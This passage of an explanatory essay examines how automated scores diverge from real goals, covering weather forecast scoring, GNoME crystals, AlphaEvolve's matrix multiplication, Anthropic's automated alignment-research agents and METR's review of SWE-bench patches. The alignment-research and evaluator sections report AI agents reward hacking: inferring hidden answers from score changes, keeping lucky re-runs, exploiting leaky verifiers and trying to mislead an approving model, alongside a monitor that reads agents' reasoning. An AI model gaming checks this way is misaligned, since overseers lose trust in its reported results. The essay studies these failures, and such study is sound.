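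The models' confidence scores helped little in choosing a pose. Before the researchers removed invalid poses, picking the pose with the highest score gave a correct structure 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random. One reason is that in about three-quarters of cases the 25 poses were all right or all wrong, so the choice made no difference. Agreement among the poses was a better guide to whether a model had succeeded at all. In the tenth of cases where the poses agreed most closely, the chosen pose was correct 96.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% in the tenth where they agreed least.

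Consistency among a model's predicted poses works as a guide to reliability because the reference structures contain one pose per complex. Broster and colleagues point out that a crystal captures a single state, while a real molecule may shift between several. A model that correctly predicted all of them would produce varied poses and look unreliable. Training a model to produce consistent poses could therefore remove some of the movement that biologists want to see.

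### Where the storm goes

Weather forecasters have had to deal with several possible outcomes for much longer. If a storm with a wind of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, and the air in the other will be still, a forecaster who predicts 20 for both towns is wrong by 20 in each, so the mean squared error is 400. A forecaster who predicts 40 for one town and 0 for the other has an error of 0 if the storm goes where predicted, and 1,600 if it doesn't, because both predictions are then wrong by 40. The average is 800, twice the error of predicting 20 for both.

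Squared error therefore favours the forecast of a moderate wind in both towns, which cannot happen. The reason is general. If the outcome Y has mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared error of a forecast f is

E[(f − Y)²] = (f − μ)² + σ².

Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), an early success for AI weather forecasting, was trained to minimise squared error. Under that score, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the mean of many sharp storms in different places is a broad, weak storm. GraphCast's forecasts therefore become smoother at longer time ranges, as the possible outcomes spread out.

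The remedy is to ask for a whole probability distribution and score that. A common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here y is the outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast was from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so forecasters gain nothing by hiding their uncertainty. For one town, the forecast "0 or 40, with equal chance" scores 20 − 10 = 10. A firm forecast of 20 scores 20, and a firm forecast of 40 scores 20 on average.

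But this score is incomplete too if forecasters apply it to each town separately, because it doesn't measure whether they predicted the right relationship between the two towns' winds. A forecast that the storm will hit both towns or neither, with equal chance, scores 10 per town, the same as the correct forecast. The energy score accounts for the relationship by treating the two winds as one point on a plane and using the distance between points in the same formula.

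| Forecast | Squared error of its average | CRPS per town | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in both towns | 400 | 20 | 28.3 |
| 40 in one named town, 0 in the other | 800 | 20 | 28.3 |
| Both towns or neither, equal chance | 400 | 10 | 25.9 |
| One town or the other, equal chance | 400 | 10 | 14.1 |

Only the last column singles out the correct forecast.

Models that forecast distributions have done very well. Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) generates many complete weather maps for the next 15 days. It beat the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. The European centre put its own AI system, trained with a form of the CRPS, into daily service in July 2025. WeatherNext 2, which Google released that November, was trained on scores calculated separately for each place,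 yet it still learned how the weather in different places is related. Its design helps, because one small set of random numbers shapes each map, so the weather in separate towns cannot vary independently.

Weather forecasting suits machine optimisation because new measurements arrive every day and show within a fortnight whether a forecast was right. Even if a forecast gave the correct probability of every outcome, people in a threatened town would still have to decide whether to evacuate. People also have to decide how much weight hurricanes should get in a score averaged over mostly ordinary weather.

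### New crystals and useful materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a system for finding new crystals, had discovered 2.2 million of them. GNoME proposes structures, uses a neural network to estimate their energy, and checks the most promising with a slower physics calculation. The results become training data for the next round.

The objective was stability. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose a new compound has an energy of −3.00 units per atom and the best known mixture has −2.95. The compound counts as stable until someone finds another compound that lowers the best mixture's energy to −3.05. The 2.2 million structures were stable compared with previously known materials, and about 381,000 remained stable when they were also compared with one another.

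CASP checks predictions against experimental results, but GNoME's search checked them against another calculation. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, which suggests that the calculation is often right. This does not give a success rate, because nobody counted the failed attempts.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the stable structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, with one element swapped for a similar one. More than 18,000 contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so they are very unlikely to have a practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to the word "materials", which they reserve for compounds that have shown some useful function.

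Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in its paper, and that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals. This answers doubts about whether the crystals can exist, but not the complaint about usefulness, which GNoME's objective never included. Google DeepMind could fairly reply that a list of stable candidates is a starting point that chemists can search for the properties they need. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, makes a similar distinction between supporting a candidate, which a prediction of this kind does, and proving a broad discovery of new materials, which it does not.

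Novelty is hard to judge even after someone has made the compound. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds from computed predictions. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the evidence and argued that about two-thirds were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share positions at random. The calculations had assumed that each element occupies its own positions, so known disordered compounds appeared in the predictions as new ordered ones.

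### Testing whether a score is complete

Some of these omissions were easy to fix once someone pointed them out. Physical validity became a set of checks because chemists already agreed on the rules and had thousands of measured crystals to set the limits from. Better formulas were enough to fix blurred storms and impossible combinations of winds. A program could also remove materials containing radioactive elements from GNoME's list in seconds.

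Novelty and usefulness have been hard to specify this way. A program can check whether a formula is already in a database, but a chemist has to judge whether swapping one element for its neighbour in the periodic table is a discovery. Usefulness depends on the application, since a battery needs different properties from a magnet. Disorder is an intermediate case, because researchers could train a model to predict it from known crystals, but only after crystallographers had recognised that it was the problem.

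One way to test a score is to give people a prediction that would earn full marks and see whether they can do what they wanted with it. CASP did this when it gave participants the measured structures. They ranked compounds no better with them, which is good evidence that structural accuracy is an incomplete objective for drug design. But better methods might have extracted more from the same structures.

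Researchers could also show experts pairs of predictions with equal scores, without saying which model produced them. If the experts consistently agreed on which prediction in a pair was better, the score would be missing something they can see. This test would probably have exposed the torn molecules before 2023, but it would not reveal faults that the experts also miss.

The most demanding test of a score is to optimise it as hard as possible and then measure the real goal. For GNoME, laboratories could draw a random sample from the 381,000 compounds, try to make every compound in it and publish the failures. They could mix the successes with compounds that chemists had found by ordinary means, and ask other chemists which ones were new and worth studying. If compounds with better stability scores were no more likely to pass, optimising stability further would be wasted effort. If a score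 still predicted success among the most extreme candidates, that would be strong evidence that it left out little of importance, at least for that use.

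## What automated search does to the objective it is given

Some AI systems routinely optimise a score as hard as they can, by producing thousands of candidate solutions, keeping the ones that score best and building on them. If the score differs from the goal, any of those candidates could score well without meeting the goal.

### Programs that compete for a score

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, look for mathematical objects by rewriting programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain the method with a network of 50 points. The aim is to join as many pairs of points as possible without making a triangle or a loop of four lines. An ordinary search would add and remove lines one at a time. FunSearch works on programs that draw networks:

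1. The user supplies a simple first program and an evaluator, which runs a program and scores what it produces.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator scores each new program, here by counting the lines and subtracting a penalty for any triangle or loop of four.
4. The best programs become the starting material for the next round.

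Many of the best networks follow a pattern that a short program can describe, so a search among programs tends to favour them over untidy networks that are only quite good. AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a good network within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, rather than programs that describe one directly. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of fast trials.

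| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to evaluate a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Programs the model writes | Millions | Thousands |
| Scores it can optimise | One | Several together |

An AlphaEvolve user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluation function (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function. The problem statement helps guide what the language model tries, but only the evaluation function determines which programs survive. If a requirement appears in the problem statement but not in the evaluation function, the search does not penalise programs that ignore it.

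### Multiplying matrices with fewer products

Matrix multiplication is a case where the evaluator can check the whole requirement. To multiply two grids of numbers, a and b, the ordinary method computes each entry of the answer, c, from a row of a and a column of b. For grids with two rows and two columns, the top-right entry is

c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22,

where the first digit gives the row and the second the column. Each of the four entries needs two products, so the method uses eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven.

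| Product | Entries that use it |
|---|---|
| p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22) | +c11, +c22 |
| p2 = (a21 + a22)·b11 | +c21, −c22 |
| p3 = a11·(b12 − b22) | +c12, +c22 |
| p4 = a22·(b21 − b11) | +c11, +c21 |
| p5 = (a11 + a12)·b22 | −c11, +c12 |
| p6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12) | +c22 |
| p7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22) | +c11 |

The top-right entry is p3 + p5. Expanding this gives a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22, and the middle terms cancel to leave the correct entry, a11·b12 + a12·b22.

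A program can check the whole scheme in the same way. Each of the four entries could contain any of the 16 products of an a with a b, so there are 64 coefficients, of which eight must be 1 and the other 56 must be 0. A scheme that passes is correct for every pair of matrices, and its score is the number of multiplications it uses.

The entries can themselves be matrices, so the saving of one product in eight repeats each time the matrices are halved. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns can be halved ten times, so the ordinary method needs 8^10 products, about 1.07 billion, and Strassen's needs 7^10, about 282 million. In general, Strassen's method needs about n^2.81 operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices, compared with n^3 for the ordinary method.

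Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for schemes into a game played by a system called AlphaTensor. The board is the table of required coefficients. Each move chooses one product and subtracts its contribution, and the game ends when every number on the board is zero. The player loses a point for each move, so the best player uses the fewest products. For 4×4 matrices, using Strassen's scheme twice takes 49 products. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the number of products for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one from 80 to 76.

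AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, according to the announcement reposted on the Lean community forum (2025). A member of the community checked the formula independently by expanding it with algebra software and confirmed that it matched the ordinary matrix product.

### The exponent

For very large n × n matrices, mathematicians describe the best possible multiplication method by its exponent, ω, the smallest power of n that the number of operations can approach. Since the answer has n² entries, ω is at least 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2025, decades of work had shown that it was below 2.371339.

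*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, to 2.371177. Dupont and colleagues reformulated the optimisation problem at the centre of the existing approach, designed a new algorithm to solve it, and used AlphaEvolve to refine that algorithm. By 2 October OpenAI had an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large. Dupont and colleagues were tuning an established method, and tuning its parameters could not have shown them that they should leave it. OpenAI's proof started instead from ways of multiplying polynomials.

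Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm for the new bound. Its basic step obtains c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications, at the price of making some of the polynomials slightly longer. By repeating this step in enough variables, Pass can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already better than the August record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

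A search for better schemes could not have shown that 9/4 is the limit. OpenAI supplied that half of the result on 24 November, with an AI-generated proof that no method can beat 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the argument. If some method beat 9/4, one could use it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows. The proof that the exponent is 9/4 also exists in Lean, for methods that add, subtract and multiply. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean files, which passed two separate checking programs.

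### What counting products leaves out

Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constant multipliers, which the exponent doesn't measure, are enormous. Maier also expects no change in practical computing. The exponent was the right objective for studying what is possible in principle, but an engineer also wants accuracy and speed on inputs of the size people use.

Even Strassen's seven products can lose accuracy. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1 and b22 = 10,000. The ordinary method gives the correct top-right entry, 1. Strassen's scheme first computes b12 − b22, which is −9,999, and the computer rounds it to −10,000. So p3 is −10,000, p5 is 10,000 and their sum, the top-right entry, is 0. The scheme still passed the check of all 64 coefficients because that check assumes exact arithmetic.

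Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *Towards automated generation of fast and accurate algorithms for recursive matrix multiplication* (2025) notes that even stable, practical fast methods have larger rounding errors than the ordinary method. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (2025) cites a proof that the strongest kind of accuracy guarantee requires a number of operations proportional to n³, so no implementation of Strassen's method can meet it.

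Schemes with the same number of products can also differ in accuracy. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) study this in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in fp8* for the 8-bit numbers that AI chips often use. For each product, they total the squared coefficients separately for its first factor, its second factor and the entries that use it, then multiply the three totals. The sum of these results over all products predicts the average squared error. In the ordinary method each product contributes 1, so the sum is 8. In Strassen's scheme p1 contributes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and each of the other six products contributes 4, so the sum is 32. The typical error grows with the square root of the sum, so Strassen's error is √(32/8) = 2 times that of the ordinary method.

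Xie and colleagues proved that the best seven-product scheme has a sum of 200/9, which still gives 5/3 the error of ordinary multiplication. Using it three levels deep would save a third of the products but multiply the predicted error by about 4.6. The prediction assumes that rounding errors are unrelated, but it was fairly accurate on real hardware. In two language models with about 70 billion parameters, the best scheme removed 10% to 55% of the extra prediction loss that Strassen's original scheme caused.

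Once someone asks for accuracy or speed, a developer can put it into the score. Fawzi and colleagues scored methods by their measured running time on a particular chip instead of by the number of multiplications, and AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster on that chip than human-designed ones. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) keeps the number of multiplications at 48 and improves the accuracy. People still have to decide how much accuracy a given gain in speed is worth, and a bank and a chatbot company may reasonably decide differently.

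### Evaluators that leak

Many mathematical problems have conditions that an evaluator can only approximate. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most of them and found a better one in several. But they also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of solving the problem. One cause was a "leaky verifier" that tested a condition only at separate points, though it had to hold everywhere.

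Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, although it equals −1 halfway between them. Someone choosing functions at random would be unlikely to pick this one, but a search that can raise its score by making the function negative somewhere will move towards functions that are negative only between the test points.

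Testing more points would rule out this function but still allow one that wiggles faster. A better fix is to allow only functions made of straight segments that join at the tested points. If such a function is not negative at any joint, it cannot be negative in between. This restriction excludes some possible solutions, but it lets the check cover the whole condition.

A correct evaluator can also guide the search badly. In a problem about making cylinders touch one another, counting the touching pairs is correct but gives no credit to cylinders that almost touch. Georgiev and colleagues found that a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better for users who were experts in the problem, because the experts gave it better advice.

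### Learning what to ask for

Experts also need time to write a good evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues worked with experts inside Google DeepMind for nine months to develop AlphaEvolve's interface before giving the system to outside mathematicians. The internal experts usually began with a clear aim, such as fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, but then spent many months discovering the "hidden constraints" and scoring methods that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some programs raised their scores by returning a type of data that the evaluator was not designed to handle.

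Eleven outside mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, and several published papers on what they found. Bäuerle and colleagues call working out a goal by experimenting "intentmaking". Their interface supports this with a trial stage, in which users run the evaluator on a few results before starting a search that may last days. Another AI model checks the setup for known kinds of reward hacking.

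This fits Simon's architect and Liang's app owner, who discover requirements by reacting to proposals. It is more striking in mathematics, where people can usually state a goal exactly. But the study groups together two different kinds of lesson. When experts learn that an evaluator accepts invalid solutions, they have found a gap in the specification. Discovering that AlphaEvolve finds more spheres when it evolves a search program than when it writes down their positions is closer to learning how to use AlphaEvolve. Bäuerle and colleagues, who also built the tool, do not count how many of the experts' months went on each kind.

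### Automated alignment researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied this kind of search to AI safety research. They asked AI agents to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. The methods were scored by performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 would mean that the weak supervisor's mistakes had not lowered the strong model's performance.

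Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each agent proposed ideas, wrote code and trained models on its own isolated computer, and the agents shared their findings on a forum. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

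The agents did better when the researchers started each one in a different, loosely described direction. Without this, they soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of research steps.

The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' computers. Agents could send predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service, which returned the PGR. They exploited this setup by using accidental patterns in the data that gave away the right answer without any supervision, keeping the luckiest of many runs, and in some cases inferring hidden answers from changes in the score. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they repaired the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

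Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on other data. The one that scored 0.97 also worked on mathematics and programming problems, which is good evidence that it didn't just exploit quirks of the original data. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming. They also used Anthropic's training system to test a method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. That method had earlier scored 0.78, but here it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

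Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, and one failed transfer is weak evidence about the others. But the research was meant to improve production models, and the search did not do that despite its nearly perfect score.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed this with a setup that was harder to exploit. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. An agent submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. The evaluator had several further defences:

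- **Several tests at once.** Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, an ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean is 0.
- **A hidden test.** One more benchmark never appeared in the agents' instructions.
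- **A check on side effects.** The evaluator rejected methods that significantly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow precise instructions.
- **A monitor.** Another AI model read the code of each method before it ran and rejected any that used test data or copied a stronger model.

For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they optimised. The gains mostly held when an AI auditor tested the models in conversations of one, three and five turns, and when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement did not generalise when agents optimised only one benchmark, so generalisation depended on the variety of tests.

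The best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a result. It also compares a few human ideas with the best of about 150 scored methods. Among 150 equally good methods with random errors in their scores, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.6 standard errors better than it is.

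Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check on side effects let these drops through because, with 200 test questions, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that abilities are unchanged. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation pushes a good that the objective omits down to its lowest possible level. Here that level was set by the smallest loss the evaluator could detect. The agents need not have caused these losses deliberately, because training a small model on a narrow task often weakens its other abilities.

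Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a production-scale model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% in the AI audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is a much better result than the 0.5 points in the first experiment, but that experiment was scored against held-out human preferences rather than by an audit. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that nobody tested whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

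### How often the agents cheated

The follow-up also gives a recent rate of reward hacking for a frontier model. A monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent re-ran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten used training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the model that approved proposals (some did more than one). Only one of the 39, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

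The 2.4% rate depends on what counts as cheating. It includes cases where the model re-ran an experiment and kept the better number, which plenty of human researchers have also done. Without those cases, the rate is 0.8%. The 2.4% figure could also be too low, because the monitor can catch only what appears in the record. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

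A low rate of cheating per attempt is less reassuring in a search, which makes many attempts. If each of 150 methods has an independent 2.4% chance of involving cheating, the chance that at least one does is 97%. The search then selects for high scores, so the share of cheats among the winners matters more than the rate per attempt, as with a verifier's false accepts. That share depends on how much cheating raises a method's score, which in this setup was not much.

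### Checking the evaluator by machine

If people cannot foresee every loophole, perhaps machines can find the loopholes before the search begins. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research system that tries this. In its autonomous mode, an AI agent chooses an open problem and writes an evaluator for it. Three checks then replace the person who would normally decide whether to trust the evaluator:

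1. **Calibration.** The system runs the evaluator on at least four cases with known outcomes. It must give valid solutions their stated values, and invalid ones must fail or score no better than the starting solution.
2. **An adversarial audit.** A second agent confirms that the problem is still open and tries to build invalid solutions that would match or beat the record. The system runs each of these through the evaluator, and if any succeeds, the first agent has to repair the evaluator.
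3. **A blind check.** After the search, a third agent receives the problem and the best solution but not the evaluator. It writes its own checker, and the system compares the two values.

Ganesan ran this mode three times, at $8 to $10 a run. One audit rejected a task because the record it cited was out of date. In another run, the scoring direction was wrong, and none of the checks detected the error.

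The design of the checks suggests how this could happen. Suppose the problem is to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the evaluator mistakenly rewards using more. Calibration compares the evaluator's values with values that the same agent supplied, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. The auditor looks for invalid solutions, and a wasteful sorting method is valid. The blind checker and the evaluator both count 180 comparisons, but none of the checks tests whether 179 would be better or worse.

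An audit of this kind is good at finding loopholes that can be demonstrated. The auditor does not have to be trusted, because running the invalid solution through the evaluator shows whether it is accepted. Failing to find a loophole is weaker evidence that none exists. The audit may also miss a requirement left out of the problem statement, because the auditor judges validity by that same statement. Ganesan's three autonomous runs also tested the checks only lightly. They all tied the existing record, so none tested the evaluators on a surprising success.

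In the other campaigns, where a person wrote the evaluator, Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within a single round of search. As a partial safeguard, the system keeps a second score private when a task has hidden data, such as later observations of the same stars. This helps against agents that fit the public score too closely, but not when both scores omit the same requirement.

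### What would show that an evaluator is safe to search against

The 64 coefficients are the whole requirement for an exact matrix multiplication scheme, and a mathematician can prove that a program checks them correctly. Stronger search therefore cannot find a wrong scheme that passes this check.

Where no such proof exists, Leike's plan in *Alignment is not solved* relies on repeatedly repairing the rubric. In the first of Anthropic's two experiments on this, every repair led to new hacks. In the second, which had many more defences, cheating was rare and almost never helped. But the tasks, models and rules also changed between the experiments, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the defences.

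Researchers could test Leike's approach by keeping the task fixed. They would run a search, repair every exploit it found, and repeat the process, counting the new exploits in each round. Once the count reached zero, they would run the search with a stronger model that had not been used in the repairs. If the count stayed at zero through several generations of models, the approach would have strong support. If each new model found new exploits, an evaluator would be safe only against searches that somebody had already run.

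Testing whether an objective can be exploited takes many attempts. If 300 independent attempts produce no exploit, the true rate is probably below 1%, but a search that makes 10,000 attempts could still find up to 100 exploits.

The machine checks need a different experiment because their main weakness is mistakes that several agents share. Researchers could plant known kinds of faults in sound evaluators, including loopholes, outdated records, reversed scores and missing requirements, and count how many of each kind the checks catch. They could then repeat the test with an auditor built on a different company's model, or one that reads the original literature instead of the first agent's problem statement. If these auditors also failed to catch the reversed scores and missing requirements, people would have to keep reading evaluators themselves.

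Neither experiment would show whether a high score still indicates a good method. To test that, Anthropic could take methods from the top, middle and bottom of an agents' leaderboard, train a production model with each, and check whether the models rank in the same order. A team optimising matrix multiplication can run the equivalent test in an afternoon by timing its methods on the chip. Testing methods for honesty would require a trusted measure of how the trained models behave over months of real use, which nobody has yet.

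## Whether work that passes the tests is work that people accept

AlphaEvolve's users had to write an evaluator before they could start a search. Software projects already have one, because programmers write tests for their own use. But a change needs more than passing tests to get into a project, because the project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official version. Researchers can compare these decisions with the test results and count how often they differ.

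### How a past fix becomes a graded task

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turns the history of public software projects into tasks for AI models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain the process:

1. Researchers look for a merged change that resolved a reported problem and also added or altered tests.
2. They restore the project's code to its state just before that change.
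3. An AI model receives the old code and the text of the report, but not the human fix or the tests.
4. The model writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code.
5. A program applies the patch and runs the tests. Some failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check the repair. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the patch has not broken anything else.

A patch has to pass every test to solve a SWE-bench task. Some of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so OpenAI released a cleaner subset (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

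These 500 tasks should suit automatic grading unusually well. They come from 12 popular Python projects, and the reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Brand and Denain point out that the selection favours small, clearly described faults over the vaguer requests that engineers often receive. If the tests omit much of what maintainers want even for these tasks, they probably omit more for other work.

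Another weakness of the tests is that programmers wrote them to accompany one particular fix, which a maintainer was going to read anyway. The tests therefore did not have to cover everything a maintainer would notice.

### What the maintainers rejected

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study for which it recruited four active maintainers to review patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one on Sphinx, which produces documentation; and one on pytest, which runs tests. These are three of the benchmark's 12 projects and supply 95 of its 500 tasks.

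The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether good work was failing the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and did not know who had written each one. METR asked them to ignore missing tests because nobody had told the models to write any. METR could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests.

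The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 before comparing it with the model's test score. If a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 24 of its patches, the raw gap is 36 points. Dividing 24 by 0.68 gives about 35, so the adjusted gap is about 25 points.

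Acceptance averaged 34.9 points below the automatic score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it after. The gap appeared in all three projects. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the human baseline, which is based on only 47 patches. Sampling error alone means the true baseline could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would make the adjusted gap roughly 16 to 30 points.

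Acceptance may also be improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence for this is weaker. The difference fell to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR counted only models that led the field at their release.

Maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not fix the reported problem, or has bugs of its own.
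- **Breaks other code:** the patch fixes the problem but damages something else.
- **Code quality:** the patch is wordy, badly styled or inconsistent with the project's standards.

Tests are supposed to catch code that doesn't work or that breaks other code, so they missed some plain errors as well as poor style. The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without working properly. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests passed, with code quality as the only fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

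METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study is more than a year old, so the figures do not describe current systems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap.

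A smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Research Update*, had found similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four passing patches would each need an average of 26 more minutes of human work, while the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours. A patch can therefore save time even if a maintainer would reject it.

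### Tests that require too much or too little

The main METR study looked mostly at patches that had passed, so it was suited to finding faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), by contrast, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

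In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail specific to one solution. One task was to make a diagram tool show the types that programmers had declared in their code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the human fix had introduced but which was not in the task description. A correct patch that gave the function another name would fail before the tests checked the patch's behaviour.

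In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematics library and written tests for all three, but the benchmark's description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A model that has seen the original fix during training can pass tests for requirements that the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required an option called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the remembered fact that Django, the web framework involved, had added an option with that name around that version. Its success therefore doesn't show that it could have worked out the requirement without having seen it.

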